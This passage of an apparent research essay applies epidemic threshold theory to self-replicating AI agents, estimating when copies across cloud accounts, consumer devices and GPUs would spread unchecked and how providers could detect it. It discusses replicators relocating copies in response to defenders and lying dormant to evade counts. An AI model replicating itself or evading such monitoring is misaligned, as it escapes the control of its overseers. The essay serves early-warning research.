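The average number of copies on the provider's accounts would rise sixfold, which the provider would surely notice. However, six times as many launches would cause the same rise without any change in R. Autocorrelation would help to tell the two causes apart, but it is weak in the provider's own records.

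### Copying, removal and coupling

The epidemic analogy does not require a replicator to have goals, because the threshold depends only on how fast copies appear and disappear. Air and colleagues consider both replicators that people release deliberately and AI agents that replicate on their own initiative. A deliberate release enters the equations as an imported case.

The evidence is strongest for copying, because Palisade's copies made further copies. But an entry in K depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. At a success rate of 19%, a copy that made two attempts would produce 0.38 new copies on average, and one that made ten would produce 1.9.

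The argument that AI replicators would be removed is inferred from how people deal with ordinary malicious software. Owners repair or replace their machines, providers close accounts and rental periods end. R would stay below 1 only if removal were faster than copying, and no test has measured whether it would be.

A little evidence suggests that host types could be coupled. Wallstreetcn reports that in Anthropic's tests a small model got another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, so a replicator might be able to cross from one host type to another. Anthropic also suggested that replicators on cheap devices might target the processors in data centres. In the example, consumer copies produce no GPU copies. If each produced 0.3 GPU copies on average, R would reach exactly 1 with no other change to K.

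The standard model also assumes plenty of uninfected hosts. This is plausible for consumer machines, but vulnerable machines with powerful GPUs may be scarce, and a successful attack may lead their owners to fix the weakness everywhere. A shortage of vulnerable hosts would weaken the signals, as in the small populations that Brett, Drake and Rohani simulated.

### Where replicators may differ from infections

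Model releases are probably the most serious problem for early warning, because they could change K abruptly. Palisade's success rates for the Claude Opus models rose from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart. If the entries of K rose in the same proportion, R could jump from 0.2 to 1, and fluctuations in the counts would have no time to slow down. In the three-type example, an 11% rise in every entry would be enough to reach the threshold.

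Developers might not hold back such a release. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes releases depend on replication ability, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its ASL-3 safeguards.

The theory would apply better if replicators in the world improved gradually, because R might then rise slowly enough to give a warning. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can replicate and evolve, and that selection improves them over time. But Hintze also found that selection lowers mutation rates and that a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which might end the improvement. One way to replicate, where a model trains its offspring by teaching it, is still infeasible for large models.

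The other possible differences from infections are inferences from the equations, since nobody has observed a population of replicators in the world.

A replicator might move its copies between hosts in response to what defenders do. If cloud providers began closing accounts faster and copies left for consumer machines, the providers would see their counts fall while the total stayed the same or rose. Random moves would only add terms to J, but moves made in response to defenders would make J depend on the defenders' latest actions, and an estimate based on the past two years could be useless.

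People usually recover from an infection one at a time, but a provider that learns to recognise a replicator could close every affected account in a day. At R = 0.90 in the example, there are about 12 copies on cloud accounts, 87 on consumer machines and 20 on GPUs. If the providers closed all 12 accounts together, about 6 accounts would be affected after one week and 10 after four, mostly because copies elsewhere would have replaced the lost ones. The providers would see their counts return quickly towards normal, even though the system's slow recovery takes 36 weeks.

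Mass bans are large disturbances with a known date, so researchers could also use them to observe recovery directly instead of inferring it from chance fluctuations. Researchers would need to track all three host types for months and exclude the ban itself when calculating variance, because a sudden drop raises the variance whatever the value of R.

Copies that pay for computing from a shared fund would compete with each other. An extra copy on a cloud account might use money that would have paid for a GPU, which would put a negative entry in J. The proof that K and J give the same threshold would no longer apply, and the slow mode could oscillate, as the two yeast strains did. If the money ran out, many copies could disappear at once. The fund's balance would need its own row and column in J, and it might recover slowly for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

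A copy might lie dormant for a while before producing others. If new copies in the example stayed dormant for four weeks on average, and nobody removed them during that time, the slow recovery time would rise from 36 to about 73 weeks while R stayed at 0.90. Longer dormancy could therefore be mistaken for an approaching threshold. Dormant copies may also be harder to find, so they could be missing from the counts.

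Dormancy is the easiest of these to include in the theory, because diseases have latent periods too. Relocation and shared funds are harder because they can change the structure of J as well as its values.

### Pooling records across providers

If the four cloud providers in the example pooled their records, the autocorrelation of their counts at a lag of ten weeks would be 0.36 instead of 0.18 when R = 0.90. The pooled records would still leave out consumer machines, where most of the slow mode is. Adding counts from consumer machines and rented GPUs would help more, because researchers could then estimate J, which would have only nine entries.

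Consumer machines would be the hardest to include, because no single provider manages them. Device makers, internet service providers and security firms each see some of these machines, and they would need to agree on what to count. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 15 cheap TV boxes together ran a single model, so 15 infected machines might be running one copy or 15.

Everyone in the pool would also have to search in the same way for the whole period, because the number of incidents found can depend heavily on the search. When Anthropic reviewed its own incidents, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did) and found three. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that it had missed and came across only while preparing material to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. This is only one case, and it concerns break-ins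 rather than replication, but it suggests that preparing records for outsiders can expose gaps in them.

An advantage of digital records over disease records is that providers could count copies every hour. Hourly counts might be necessary, because Palisade's chain made three copies in under three hours. If defenders removed copies just as fast, the recovery time could be a day or two even at R = 0.9, and weekly counts would miss the slowing. If replicators spread slowly, as Anthropic expects, daily or weekly counts might be enough.

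### Malware counts by device type

Ordinary malicious software could provide a real test of the theory. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) describes the threat from AI replicators as less novel than it seems. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, already occupy some of the same hosts.

The closest example is the Kimwolf botnet. Cybernews reports that it had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, and Wallstreetcn reports more than two million at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. These figures suggest that a replicator could find many vulnerable consumer machines. But each figure is a total at one time, with only a rough breakdown by device type, so they cannot show whether infections on any type were fading more slowly as the botnet approached its threshold.

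A useful dataset would give daily or weekly infections for each type of device, starting before the malware could sustain itself, and record how long each infection lasted and which type of device it came from. Without the source of each infection, researchers would have to infer the coupling between device types from lagged covariances. Botnet records often begin only once the network is large enough to attract attention, when R has probably been above 1 for a while. An operator can also add a new method of attack overnight, so many botnets may have crossed the threshold too suddenly to show critical slowing down beforehand. Data on such jumps would still help researchers estimate how much warning to expect if a new AI model changed K in the same way.
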